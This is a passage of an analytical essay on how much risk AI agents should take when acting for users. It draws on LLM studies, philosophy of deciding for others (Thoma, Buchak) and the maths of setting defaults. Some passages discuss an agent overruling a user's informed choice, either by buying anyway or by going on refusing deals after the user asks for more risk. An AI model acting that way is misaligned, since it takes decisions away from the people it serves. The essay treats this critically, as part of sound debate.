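Sun and colleagues suggest that training on many people's ratings averages out their attitudes, which would put models near the human mean. They also accept that behaviour alone can't identify the cause. The decisive experiment would be to retrain the same model with one training stage changed, but only the developers could do that for the commercial models in these studies.

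### How far instructions move it

A short instruction can override a model's default. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played a game about a race to develop AI, with instructions that set their risk tolerance at one of six levels. Raising it from the lowest level to the highest increased the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 people who played, scores on a separate risk test had almost no relation to how unsafely they played. The paper treats such an instruction as a strong command rather than evidence of a stable preference.

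The effect of strong commands on a model's risk-taking is hard to adjust precisely. When Tak and colleagues told their Qwen model to act even mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though the guaranteed sum was worth more than the gamble. The team also added a fear signal to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This produced smaller and less reliable shifts, but the model still gambled more when the gamble was better.

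*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found prompting ineffective at making models match particular utility functions, a much harder target than "be bolder". This need not contradict the earlier findings, because an instruction can push a model a long way in roughly the right direction and still miss the setting a user asked for. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had more success at producing graded levels of risk-taking. It gave a Llama model eight risk personas in a foraging game, and the model's measured willingness to take risks rose steadily from one persona to the next.

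Instructions can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older models, including GPT-4o, bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. A risk-seeking persona increased the share of plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66%, but the bids hardly changed. A risk-averse persona led the models to talk more about risk and bid worse, raising the average error from $3.20 to $4.71.

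Information about a user can change a model's risk tolerance even if nobody intends it to. In the investor questionnaire study, the models gave the highest risk scores to the youngest age group, higher scores to wealthier people, and much lower scores to people who had never invested. An agent that knows its user's age may therefore already be adjusting its risk tolerance, even though the differences between age groups are far too small to predict what one person wants.

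Further training gives finer control. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the desired risk level as an input and can handle levels that were not in its training data. A developer could adjust such a model for each user without training separate copies.

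### What nobody has tested

None of these studies includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026. The most closely related models with published results are GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, and their behavior differs so much that it would be unwise to guess a newer model's risk attitudes from its general ability.

Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even-odds gambles, while buying from the unknown seller carries a small chance of a large loss. They warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. A finished product also adds the developer's instructions, approval steps and memories of the user, any of which could change the model's risk attitude. A developer could measure the finished agent's attitude by giving it a few hundred simulated purchases, with different odds, losses, bank balances and languages,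 before it handles anyone's money.

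## Whose attitude should govern a decision made for someone else

A developer who can measure and adjust an agent's attitude to risk still has to decide what that attitude should be. Philosophers disagree about whether someone deciding for another person has to adopt that person's attitude, though copying the user seems the obvious choice. The disagreement is easiest to see with one agent and one user whose attitude is already known.

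In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. The safe treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The risky treatment has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. The patient values every year equally. A risk-neutral patient would take the risky treatment, but a patient who took the safe one wouldn't seem irrational. A relative who has to choose for the patient could therefore agree with them about the odds and the value of each year and still not know which treatment to pick.

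### Three views

Thoma sorts the plausible answers into three views:

- **Deferential:** use the patient's own attitude, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.
- **Required:** use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever the patient's attitude is.
- **Permissive:** use any rational attitude, including your own.

Some defenders of deference argue that people's risk attitudes help determine what is good for them. If so, the safe treatment is better for a cautious patient, even though the risky one is better for a risk-neutral patient with the same illness. Others appeal to autonomy, arguing that the patient's way of weighing the dangers should decide because it is the patient's life. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk-seeking patients* summarises Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should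 consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as which outcomes they prefer. Zhou (2026) also argues for deference when the patient's attitude is known, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis that covers therapeutic uses of AI.

Even an adviser who defers fully to a client has some choices to make. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who wants safe investments now and the assurance of enough money at retirement. Safe investments usually grow more slowly, so an adviser who respects the client's caution this year may leave the client short of money at retirement.

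The philosopher Luc Bovens argues for the permissive view on the grounds that people feel responsible for what happens while they are in charge, so they may reasonably choose more cautiously for others than those others would choose for themselves. Thoma replies that if the attitude is up to the decision-maker, it is unclear why extra caution should be allowed but not extra boldness.

Bovens's argument fits AI agents poorly. The sense of responsibility would have to belong to the developer, who usually won't hear about the purchase and may have money at stake. A company that takes a cut of its agent's transactions, as Meta plans to, could describe a risk-tolerant setting as its own reasonable attitude. Human professionals have some leeway to decline to help with a client's choice, but that is different from making another choice in the client's name. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that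 a doctor needn't order every test an anxious patient wants, and that a financial adviser needn't help a client put everything into cryptocurrency.

### If the gamble pays off

Whether deference to a person's risk attitude is required depends largely on why risk attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a fairly cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings. The bet could have lost everything, but it succeeds and leaves the client with slightly more than a safer investment would have. Has the client lost anything they value?

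On the instrumental view, a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting what you want. The client wanted money and has more of it, so the answer is no. On the intrinsic view, people also care about the risks themselves. The client wanted the savings kept out of danger, and they weren't, so the answer is yes.

Thoma argues that if the intrinsic view is right, the usual reasons for a relative to respect a patient's wishes about outcomes are also reasons to respect the patient's wishes about risk. If the instrumental view is right, a relative who uses a different but reasonable strategy is still pursuing the patient's own goals, so the case for deferring to the patient's attitude to risk is much weaker.

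Thoma compares a merely instrumental attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for that person has no duty to take the left one. Risk attitudes may matter more than such a habit, perhaps because they are part of a person's character or resemble a resolution about how to live. But Thoma doubts that people generally want a delegate to share their risk attitudes. A cautious person, for example, might be happy for someone more daring to act for them.

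The adviser example probably makes the intrinsic view look stronger than it is. Risking everything for slightly more than a safe return is probably a bad bet on average, so a risk-neutral adviser would refuse it too. The adviser may also have wronged the client by not asking first, which Clatterbuck and colleagues treat as a separate question. Thoma's choice between two treatments is a cleaner test because the risky treatment is better on average. If the relative chooses that treatment for a cautious patient who then loses no years, it is much less clear what the patient has missed.

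Most people's attitudes to risk may be partly instrumental and partly intrinsic. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. They may have different strategies, or Pat may value the safety of being early for its own sake. Thoma warns that the two kinds of caution would be hard to tell apart in practice.

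How much an agent should defer to Pat's caution depends partly on why she is cautious. Suppose she dislikes risk only because it makes her anxious. If an agent books a tight connection without telling her, she won't feel anxious about it until something goes wrong. That isn't a good reason to hide the risk from her, but it does weaken the argument for deferring to her when the agent acts without her knowledge. If she cares about the chance of missing the flight in itself, the argument is just as strong whether or not she knows about the connection.

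### A proxy or a ready-made tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these views to two models of an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer sets the tool's risk attitude or tightly limits it. Among people, a personal assistant or the executor of a will is a kind of proxy, while a travel agent is closer to a tool.

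Their example of a tool is a short menu of investment portfolios from the American broker Charles Schwab. Experts choose each portfolio's mix of shares, bonds and cash, and the customer picks a level of risk after seeing how each one would have performed from 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Shares | $10,000 would have become | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
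| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

A customer can understand this menu without knowing about individual shares. An agent that bought things could come with similar figures, such as how often its purchases went wrong and how much it saved. A proxy fitted to one person would start with no such record.

Clatterbuck and colleagues expect proxies to go with the intrinsic view and deference, and tools with the instrumental view and a required or permissive attitude, but these pairings do not always hold. Thoma notes that someone who agrees to act as a proxy seems to take on a duty to follow instructions. So a user who has told an agent never to buy from unfamiliar shops has a claim to be obeyed, even if their caution is only a strategy.

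The same agent can also play both roles. When it searches for flights, it resembles a travel agent, and the user mostly cares about the result. When it answers email in the user's name, other people judge the user by what it writes. If it promises delivery to a client by Friday with a 60% chance of meeting that date, the client will think the user is reckless. A developer therefore has more reason to match the user's attitude to risk in correspondence than in search.

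### When the agent doesn't know the user's attitude

An agent that knows nothing about its user, as is common on the first day, cannot defer to the user's attitude to risk. Lara Buchak proposes a rule for such cases, the Risk Principle, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Under this rule, someone deciding for another person should choose as if that person had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If the decision-maker knows that the person's attitude is different, they should use that attitude instead.

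In one of Buchak's examples, an acquaintance has shoulder pain that is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks people may reasonably choose either treatment for themselves but should choose ice for the acquaintance.

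She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, since on her account there is a default for risk but none for flavours. If you learn that most people prefer chocolate, that is a good enough reason to buy it. But if a sizeable minority would not risk the heat, learning that most people would isn't a good enough reason to apply it.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, adds the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if it turned out that all the passengers would have preferred to go without them.

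Both examples may be convincing partly because the harm is so large. A risk-neutral driver could also accept a short delay to avoid a small chance of death, and a risk-neutral friend would choose ice if intense pain were bad enough. To support the Risk Principle, an example needs a risky option that is better on average and still seems wrong to choose for someone else.

The unknown seller is such a test, since the deal is worth $40 on average. Buchak's formal theory, risk-weighted expected utility, shows what her principle implies for it. List the outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let p₂ be the probability of doing at least as well as the second-worst outcome, p₃ the probability of doing at least as well as the third-worst, and so on. Then

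REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The risk function r turns each probability into a weight, for example by squaring it, as in the earlier calculation. It satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never decreases as the probability rises.

If each dollar has the same value, the unknown seller's deal is worth −500 + r(0.9) × 600.

| Risk function | Attitude | Value of the deal | Highest acceptable chance of trouble |
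|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p^0.5 | Bold | +$69 | 30.6% |
| r(p) = p | Risk neutral | +$40 | 16.7% |
| r(p) = p² | Cautious | −$14 | 8.7% |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | Near the limit of reasonable caution | −$39 | 7.0% |

The last row relies on Buchak's estimate, which she calls very speculative, that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of outcomes up to about five times as much as the better half. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, translates this into r(0.5) = 1/6, which is close to what p^2.5 gives. Someone who never left home for fear of a car accident would be consistent but unreasonable, so an agent following the principle wouldn't assume that attitude.

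The most cautious reasonable agent still takes good outcomes into account. Suppose half of the orders that go wrong end in a full refund. The user then has a 5% chance of losing $500, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 90% chance of saving $100. Under r(p) = p^2.5, the deal is worth

−500 + 0.95^2.5 × 500 + 0.9^2.5 × 100 ≈ −500 + 440 + 77 = +$17

so the agent buys. A rule that considered only the worst case would still refuse, because a $500 loss remains possible.

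An agent could instead assume that a new user has the typical attitude to risk for their age or country. Buchak is unsure whether that would be justified, but under her principle such information counts to the extent that it gives real knowledge of the person. Nationality would count for little, because people in the same country differ so much.

### Losses and missed gains

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak considers the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of good ones. A client whose financial planner is too cautious misses a chance of a higher income, and future income is worth having for the same reasons as present savings. Treating the loss of savings as much more important than the missed income is already a form of strong risk aversion. If so, the Risk Principle assumes the caution it is supposed to justify.

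In the example of the unknown seller, the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. If the user is risk neutral and the agent refuses, the user misses a deal worth $40 to them. If the user's risk attitude is described by p^2.5 and the agent buys, the user gets a deal they consider as bad as losing $39. The size of the mistakes therefore gives the agent almost no reason to prefer refusing.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also say that Buchak gives no justification for treating the two differently. In 2019 she wrote that she didn't know why the asymmetry exists, only that it matches our considered practices. But her 2017 article contains the beginnings of an answer. Whenever another choice would have turned out better, the decision-maker owes the person an explanation, which must be stronger the worse off the person ends up. If you applied heat and the person is now in intense pain, "It might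 have been a spasm" is a poor explanation.

The best reply to the objection that this only restates the asymmetry is that concern for people who end up badly off can come from fairness, without any dislike of gambling. Buchak cites an experiment by Eric Nord in which people deciding how to distribute health benefits counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, though most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. If choosing for a stranger resembles distributing benefits among the different people the stranger might turn out to be, the same extra concern for the worst off applies. Buchak (2026) bases a general account of taking risks for others on this connection.

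This defence answers the charge of circularity only for those who accept the comparison. Only one of a user's possible future selves will exist, so they are not separate people with competing claims, and the one who does exist might have preferred the better odds. Thoma also asks why fairness between future selves shouldn't require caution even when the user's attitude is known. Buchak answers that a user who considers the risk worth taking provides a new justification for it, which replaces the ordinary one.

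A narrower defence rests on property and consent. Spending a user's $500 without permission seems worse than failing to find them a bargain, and courts are more willing to compensate people for losses than for missed gains. This is a good reason for an agent to get permission before it spends. It is a much weaker reason for extreme caution once the user has asked for a purchase and the agent is choosing between two shops, since it will spend the money either way.

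Caution is also harder to defend when every option is bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even if its expected utility is lower. Consider the user with $600 who will lose their home unless they can pay $650 in rent. Suppose keeping the home is worth 100, losing it but keeping the $600 is worth 10, and losing both the home and $500 is worth 0. Under r(p) = p^2.5, the agent takes the deal if its chance of success is above about 40%, while a risk-neutral agent takes it above 10%. Hecht's argument could allow the deal even below 10%, because it is the user's only chance of a decent outcome. The philosopher Julian Jonker concludes nearly the opposite, that we owe vulnerable people especially cautious choices when we don't know their attitudes to risk.

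Other published replies mostly concern the theory Buchak builds on the principle, about how to share benefits between people. Jacob Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that her method sometimes recommends choices that everyone affected would rationally reject. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), rejects the assumptions Buchak needs to get from individual choices to a just society. Mogensen finds no satisfactory way to extend the principle to future generations. A developer could accept all three criticisms and still use the Risk Principle for a single user.

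### Expected utility and paternalism

The main alternative to cautious defaults is to require risk neutrality about what the user values. Health economists often do something like this when they measure treatments in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and recommend the treatment with the highest average. If the patient's health would be equally good under both of Thoma's treatments, these economists would recommend the risky one for everyone, because patients would lose 1.8 years on average rather than 2.

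An agent that worked this way would give a missed gain the same weight as an equal loss, so the objection to Buchak wouldn't apply. It could also correct for users' mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people who choose every retirement investment cautiously will very probably end up with much less money, and that some caution may come from errors in reasoning. An agent that copied such a user's caution would repeat those errors.

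An agent that applied expected utility theory correctly would still need to know what losing $500 means to its user, because the unknown seller's deal can suit someone with $1,000 but not someone with $600. It would defer to the user on what matters and overrule the user only on how to pursue it.

That is still enough for a charge of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices without their consent because you think it will benefit them. If a user understands the odds and says no, an agent that buys anyway has taken over the user's decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that even if risk attitudes are only instrumental, people's interest in running their own lives is a reason not to interfere. They accept that stronger reasons can outweigh this reason, for instance in an emergency when there is no time to ask.

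The charge of paternalism is weaker against a setting that the user can change. An agent that maximises expected utility until the user tells it otherwise doesn't override the user's decision, because the user hasn't made one. Used this way, expected utility is an alternative to Buchak's default but is compatible with deference. A cautious agent can also be paternalistic if it keeps refusing deals after the user has understood the danger and asked for more risk. Buchak avoids this by deferring to known attitudes.

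### How people choose for others

Philosophers' intuitions conflict here. Buchak thinks people feel bound to follow another person's risk attitude when they know it, while Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to be more cautious. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) reviewed studies, some of which found that people make riskier choices for others, some safer ones, and some no difference. Thoma reports that Polman and Wu concluded that people's predictions of what others would choose are relatively unrelated to what they choose for them. Most people therefore don't seem to follow a strong norm of deference.

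On average, people take about as much risk for others as for themselves, so they don't follow a general norm of caution when deciding for someone else. This finding comes from *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), which combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. The difference varied with the kind of decision and whether the options were described as gains or losses. In medical decisions, people tend to accept less risk for others. They are more likely to choose a treatment that prevents a deadly illness for someone else than for themselves, and more likely to refuse one that could be fatal.

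Fear of blame may explain some of this caution. *Self-Other Differences in Decision Making Under Risk* (2018) reports two studies in which people made safer choices for others when gains were at stake but not when losses were. The difference disappeared when both options were uncertain, which fits the idea that people feel responsible for a failed gamble when they could have picked a certain option. Developers are in a similar position when they decide whether an agent should buy or do nothing, and they may prefer doing nothing because nobody will blame them for missing a bargain the user never saw.

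None of this shows that people are right to choose as they do. Thoma points out that only the permissive view would clear them of regularly failing in their duties, but they may indeed be failing. They may also try to defer to the other person's attitude and guess it wrong. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68% of the time.

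There is much less evidence about whether people want a delegate to match their own attitude. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a 1992 study, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly others should follow their instructions about continuing treatment if they developed advanced dementia. Thirty-nine per cent wanted no departures from their instructions, 31% would give their doctor and surrogate complete freedom to override them in the patient's best interests, and the rest fell in between.

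Those patients were discussing life-sustaining treatment, and their answers may not carry over to shopping or travel. But the answers suggest that how much risk people accept is a separate question from how closely they want a delegate to copy them. An agent could ask its user both. A cautious user might want the agent to refuse every deal they would refuse, or might be glad if it accepted more risk than they would.

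## Choosing one default for people who differ

Many users will never tell an agent how much risk they accept, and the developer has to pick one setting for all of them. Any setting will be too bold for some and too cautious for others. Choosing a default therefore means deciding which error is worse and which people to take into account.

### Balancing two kinds of error

Let T be a user's risk tolerance and d the agent's default, both on the same scale from cautious to bold. If d is above T, the agent is too bold for that user, and each unit of the gap adds a to the total loss. If d is below T, the agent is too cautious, and each unit adds b. The best default minimizes the total loss across users.

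Suppose the developer raises d slightly. For each unit of the rise, everyone below d loses a and everyone above d gains b. Raising d is worthwhile until the two sides balance:

a × share of people below d = b × share of people above d

The two shares add up to 1, so

share of people below d = b / (a + b)

If being too bold is as bad as being too cautious, half of users should have a risk tolerance below the default, so the default is the median. If being too bold is three times as bad (a = 3b), only a quarter should be below it, so the default is the 25th percentile.

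Suppose five users have risk tolerances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. If each point by which the default is too bold for a user does as much harm as each point by which it is too cautious, the best default is the median, 30. If each point of excess boldness does three times as much harm, the best default is 20. If the harm instead grows with the square of the gap between the default and the user's tolerance, the best default is the mean, which is 40 here because the boldest user pulls it up.

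Buchak's rule for deciding on behalf of a stranger instead picks the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, however few people have it. To set the default at even the 5th percentile of risk tolerance by weighing harms, a developer would have to believe that being too bold is 19 times as bad as being too cautious.

| Rule | Default for the five users | Default if tolerance follows a normal distribution |
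|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (a = b) | 30 | The mean |
| Boldness costs three times as much (a = 3b) | 20 | 0.67 standard deviations below the mean |
| Squared gap | 40 | The mean |
| Buchak's rule | 10, if that is reasonable | Depends on what counts as reasonable |

### What the rules assume

The median and the 25th percentile are right only if the harm rises in proportion to the gap. That fits mistakes that are all about equally bad, such as having to return unwanted goods. But some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a user would accept up to an 8% chance of trouble from an unknown seller, and the agent accepts up to 12%. They disagree only about deals between 8% and 12%. If the agent's limit were 16%, there would be about twice as many disputed deals, and the average one would be about twice as bad from the user's point of view. Doubling the gap therefore roughly quadruples the harm,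 which is a good argument for the squared rule.

Squared errors can also be weighted unequally. If a default that is too bold for someone is three times as bad as one that is too cautious by the same amount, and risk tolerance follows a normal distribution, the best default is about 0.44 standard deviations below the mean, or the 33rd percentile.

The median is more practical, though, because the same user is in the middle whether a developer records the highest chance of trouble each user accepts or the logarithm of that chance. The mean can change with the scale, and it is easier to manipulate, since a user who wants 60 can raise it by claiming to want 100.

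Choosing a and b is harder than choosing the formula. T already includes how much users dislike losses, so making a large because losing $500 hurts more than missing a $100 saving would count that dislike twice. With the unknown seller, wrongly refusing and wrongly buying were about equally bad, which suggests giving a and b similar values.

Two better reasons to weight bold errors (a) more heavily than cautious ones (b) are that they are often harder to reverse and that they do more harm to people with little risk capacity. A user who sees that the agent has turned down a deal can often tell it to go ahead, but may be unable to undo a purchase. Suppose bold errors do six times as much harm as cautious ones to the poorest third of users, and the same harm to everyone else. The average a is then 8/3 of b. If risk tolerance is unrelated to wealth, the greater harm to the poorest third lowers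 the best default for everyone from the median to the 27th percentile of tolerance.

Developers may also set b too low, because users complain about bad purchases but seldom know about good deals their agent rejected.

### A default for each country

Giving each country its own default would reduce the errors only slightly, because differences between countries account for 9% of the variation in willingness to take risks in the Global Preference Survey.

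Call someone mismatched if the agent's setting is more than half a standard deviation from their own attitude. That is a noticeable gap, about the average difference between a 20-year-old and a 65-year-old in the survey. If tolerance follows a normal distribution and the global default is at the mean, the mismatched share is

P(|Z| > 0.5) ≈ 62%

where Z is a standard normal variable. If each country has a default at its own mean, the remaining spread is √0.91, or 0.954 standard deviations, and the share is

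P(|Z| > 0.5 / 0.954) ≈ 60%

So 76 separate defaults would, on balance, help fewer than two people in every hundred. The average gap would shrink by 4.6% whatever the ratio of a to b, as long as each default is set at the best percentile.

The calculation assumes that attitudes follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every country, which can only be roughly true. Noise in the survey matters more. If 15% of the true variation lies between countries, national defaults reduce the mismatched share of people to 59%, and if 27% does, to 56%. Even if half did, which Falk and colleagues consider an upper limit, 48% of people would still be mismatched.

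Asking each user one question about their risk tolerance would probably help much more than setting the default by nationality. The self-ratings discussed earlier had a reliability of 0.61. If that unreliability were the only error in measuring the attitude that matters for the agent's task, a default based on the rating would leave about 42% of people mismatched. This estimate is optimistic because self-ratings agree only weakly with other measures, but they could perform much worse than this and still be a better guide than nationality.

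The best argument for national defaults is that they would keep an agent's errors within a country from falling mostly in one direction. In a country with the average score for sub-Saharan Africa, a global default at the mean would be far too cautious for about 43% of people and far too bold for 19%. A national default would make each figure 30%, which hardly changes the total but balances the errors.

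### Does sorting by nationality stereotype people?

Under national defaults, a Japanese user who loves risk might get a cautious agent because of what other Japanese people told an interviewer. That user could fairly object. A defender of national defaults can reply that a global default also treats people as typical of a group, just a larger one. This is true, but a global default doesn't single anyone out for different treatment.

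The reasoning behind national defaults would also support different defaults for men and women. Women are on average slightly less willing to take risks than men, so a developer could reduce the total mismatch very slightly by giving women a more cautious agent, but few people would defend doing so. The case for national defaults is stronger, because nationality accounts for about 9% of the variation in risk tolerance and sex for less than 1%, but the benefit is still small.

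National defaults could also do harm. A developer who followed the survey's scores would give its most risk-tolerant agents to users in Africa and the Middle East. But the survey's draw involved no losses, and many users there have little money to fall back on, so the scores are a bad reason to let an agent risk $500 of their money.

A developer would also have to decide which country a user belongs to. An Indian engineer in Dubai might have an Indian passport, a phone set to English and an account registered in the United Arab Emirates.

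None of this rules out treating countries differently for other reasons. If shoppers in one country have a legal right to a refund and shoppers in another don't, the same purchase is riskier in the second country. An agent can take that into account without assuming anything about the shoppers' characters.

### Whose attitudes count

A global default depends on how much each group counts. A company might count its current users, only those who pay, everyone its agents affect, or each country equally. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe alignment as a relationship that includes society at large, which favours counting a wide group, including people such as a partner who shares a user's bank account but never uses the agent.

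The survey's regional averages show how much this choice could change a default set at the mean. For current users, the table uses the rough number of participants from each region in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interview study of Claude users. The mix of paying users is invented.

| Who counts | Default, in standard deviations from the survey's mean |
|---|---|
| Each surveyed country equally | +0.01 |
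| Everyone in the world equally | About 0.00 |
| Current users, in the proportions of Anthropic's study | 0.00 |
| Paying users, if 50% live in the United States, Canada or Australia, 30% in Western Europe and 20% in East Asia | +0.02 |
| Only the United States, Canada and Australia | +0.15 |
| Only Western Europe | −0.11 |
| Only sub-Saharan Africa | +0.34 |

Which broad group the default represents hardly matters, mainly because regional differences cancel out. South and East Asia have just over half of the world's people and are slightly cautious, while sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% and is much bolder. Even a default for sub-Saharan Africa alone would be only 0.34 above the mean. Treating too much boldness as three times as bad as too much caution lowers the default by 0.67, so that decision may matter more than which countries the default represents.

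A more realistic problem is a default designed for one region and used in another. If a company fitted its agent to the average for the United States, Canada and Australia and then sold it in Western Europe, the agent would be more risk-tolerant than about 61% of people there, instead of half.

The regional averages also describe whole populations, and early users differ from other people in their countries. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home tend to be young, male and urban. Nearly two-thirds of them said they try or adopt new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Falk and colleagues' estimates imply that 25-year-olds are about 0.18 standard deviations more willing to take risks than 45-year-olds. A user base that young would therefore shift the default more than any choice between the broad groups in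 the table. A default learned from early users would become too risk-tolerant as older people started to use agents.

Counting purchases instead of people could add to this bias. Someone who lets an agent buy things every day is probably more comfortable with risk than someone who does so once a month, and would count thirty times as much.

### The limits of adding people up

All of these calculations assume either that a unit of mismatch is equally bad for everyone or that the developer knows how much worse it is for some people. People's choices between gambles can't establish either assumption. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten still describes the same choices, but it makes that person count ten times as much in a total. Using the median has the same problem, because it gives everyone's errors the same weight, which is also a way of comparing people.

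The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known result on this subject in 1955. If individuals and society all maximise expected utility, the individuals agree on the probabilities, and society prefers whatever every individual prefers, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and people often disagree about probabilities.

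Combining people's preferences into one default is hard when they differ in both their beliefs and their values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs into one set of probabilities, combine their values separately, and then maximise expected utility. They required the method to respect unanimous beliefs and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only methods that meet both requirements take the group's beliefs from a single member, called a dictator. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, used a different framework and found that requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences leads to either a form of dictatorship or a contradiction, depending on how strict the requirement is. There are exceptions,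 such as groups whose members share the same probabilities or the same utilities.

Two users considering the unknown seller show what goes wrong. Asha thinks the chance of trouble is 2% and weighs losses five times as heavily as gains. Bram puts it at 16% and weighs losses and gains equally. The deal is worth

Asha: 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 5 × 500 = +48

Bram: 0.84 × 100 − 0.16 × 500 = +4

so both would buy. But if an agent averages their beliefs (9%) and their weights on losses (3), it gets

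0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 3 × 500 = −44

and refuses a deal that both of them want.

The agent isn't obviously wrong. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, each at least 85% sure that he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to favour the duel. This is usually called spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should have to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. This weaker condition makes it possible to average both beliefs and tastes.

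*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) also combines beliefs and values, but uses a geometric average for beliefs. For Asha and Bram, this gives a 5.9% chance of trouble and makes the deal worth about +6, so the agent buys. Under the previous method, which is also respectable, the agent would not buy.

An agent can avoid much of this trouble because it doesn't need its users' beliefs about sellers. It can estimate the chance of fraud from the shop's record and use that figure for both Asha and Bram, instead of averaging their guesses. If the figure were 9%, Asha would refuse and Bram would accept. Their remaining disagreement would be about how much risk to accept, which the default has to settle.

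But shared probabilities aren't always enough for consistent aggregation. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, shows that it can still fail if people depart from expected utility, for example because they dislike unknown odds. The proof covers a broad class of preferences. It assumes that tastes differ enough, that society follows unanimous preferences, and that society prefers an option that is better whatever happens. These conditions can all hold only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs, which many people don't do.

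These theorems are only a limited objection to a default, because they concern a group that must rank every possible gamble consistently. A developer has to choose only one starting point, and Asha's purchases don't bind Bram. The theorems do undermine the idea that users as a group have a risk attitude that the developer could discover. A developer who says that the default reflects what its users want has still chosen how to weigh their differing preferences.

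### Asking the public

If no formula can supply the weights, the developer could ask the public to help choose them. People may accept a default they dislike if they had a fair say in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both consulted the public about how AI should behave, but in their main published exercises neither company asked how much risk an agent should take for its user.

In June 2023, OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results of a consultation described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans suggested and ranked endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe. Their answers concerned priorities for safety and governance, which don't necessarily show how much risk they would want their own agents to take, since someone can want strict regulation of AI companies and still want a shopping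 agent that takes risks.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 American adults vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. The sample matched the adult population on age, sex, income and region, but the team excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and the team turned the most widely accepted statements into 75 principles for training a model.

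None of the public's 75 principles covers how much risk to take with a user's money, time or files. The nearest ones are about asking for clarification when unsure, giving information only with high confidence in it, and respecting human autonomy. Anthropic's own list, which the team used for comparison, included a preference for responses suggesting that the assistant is "cautious and happy to be conservative". The public's list has no close equivalent. That doesn't show the public rejected caution, because the researchers' 21 opening statements didn't raise the subject in those terms either.

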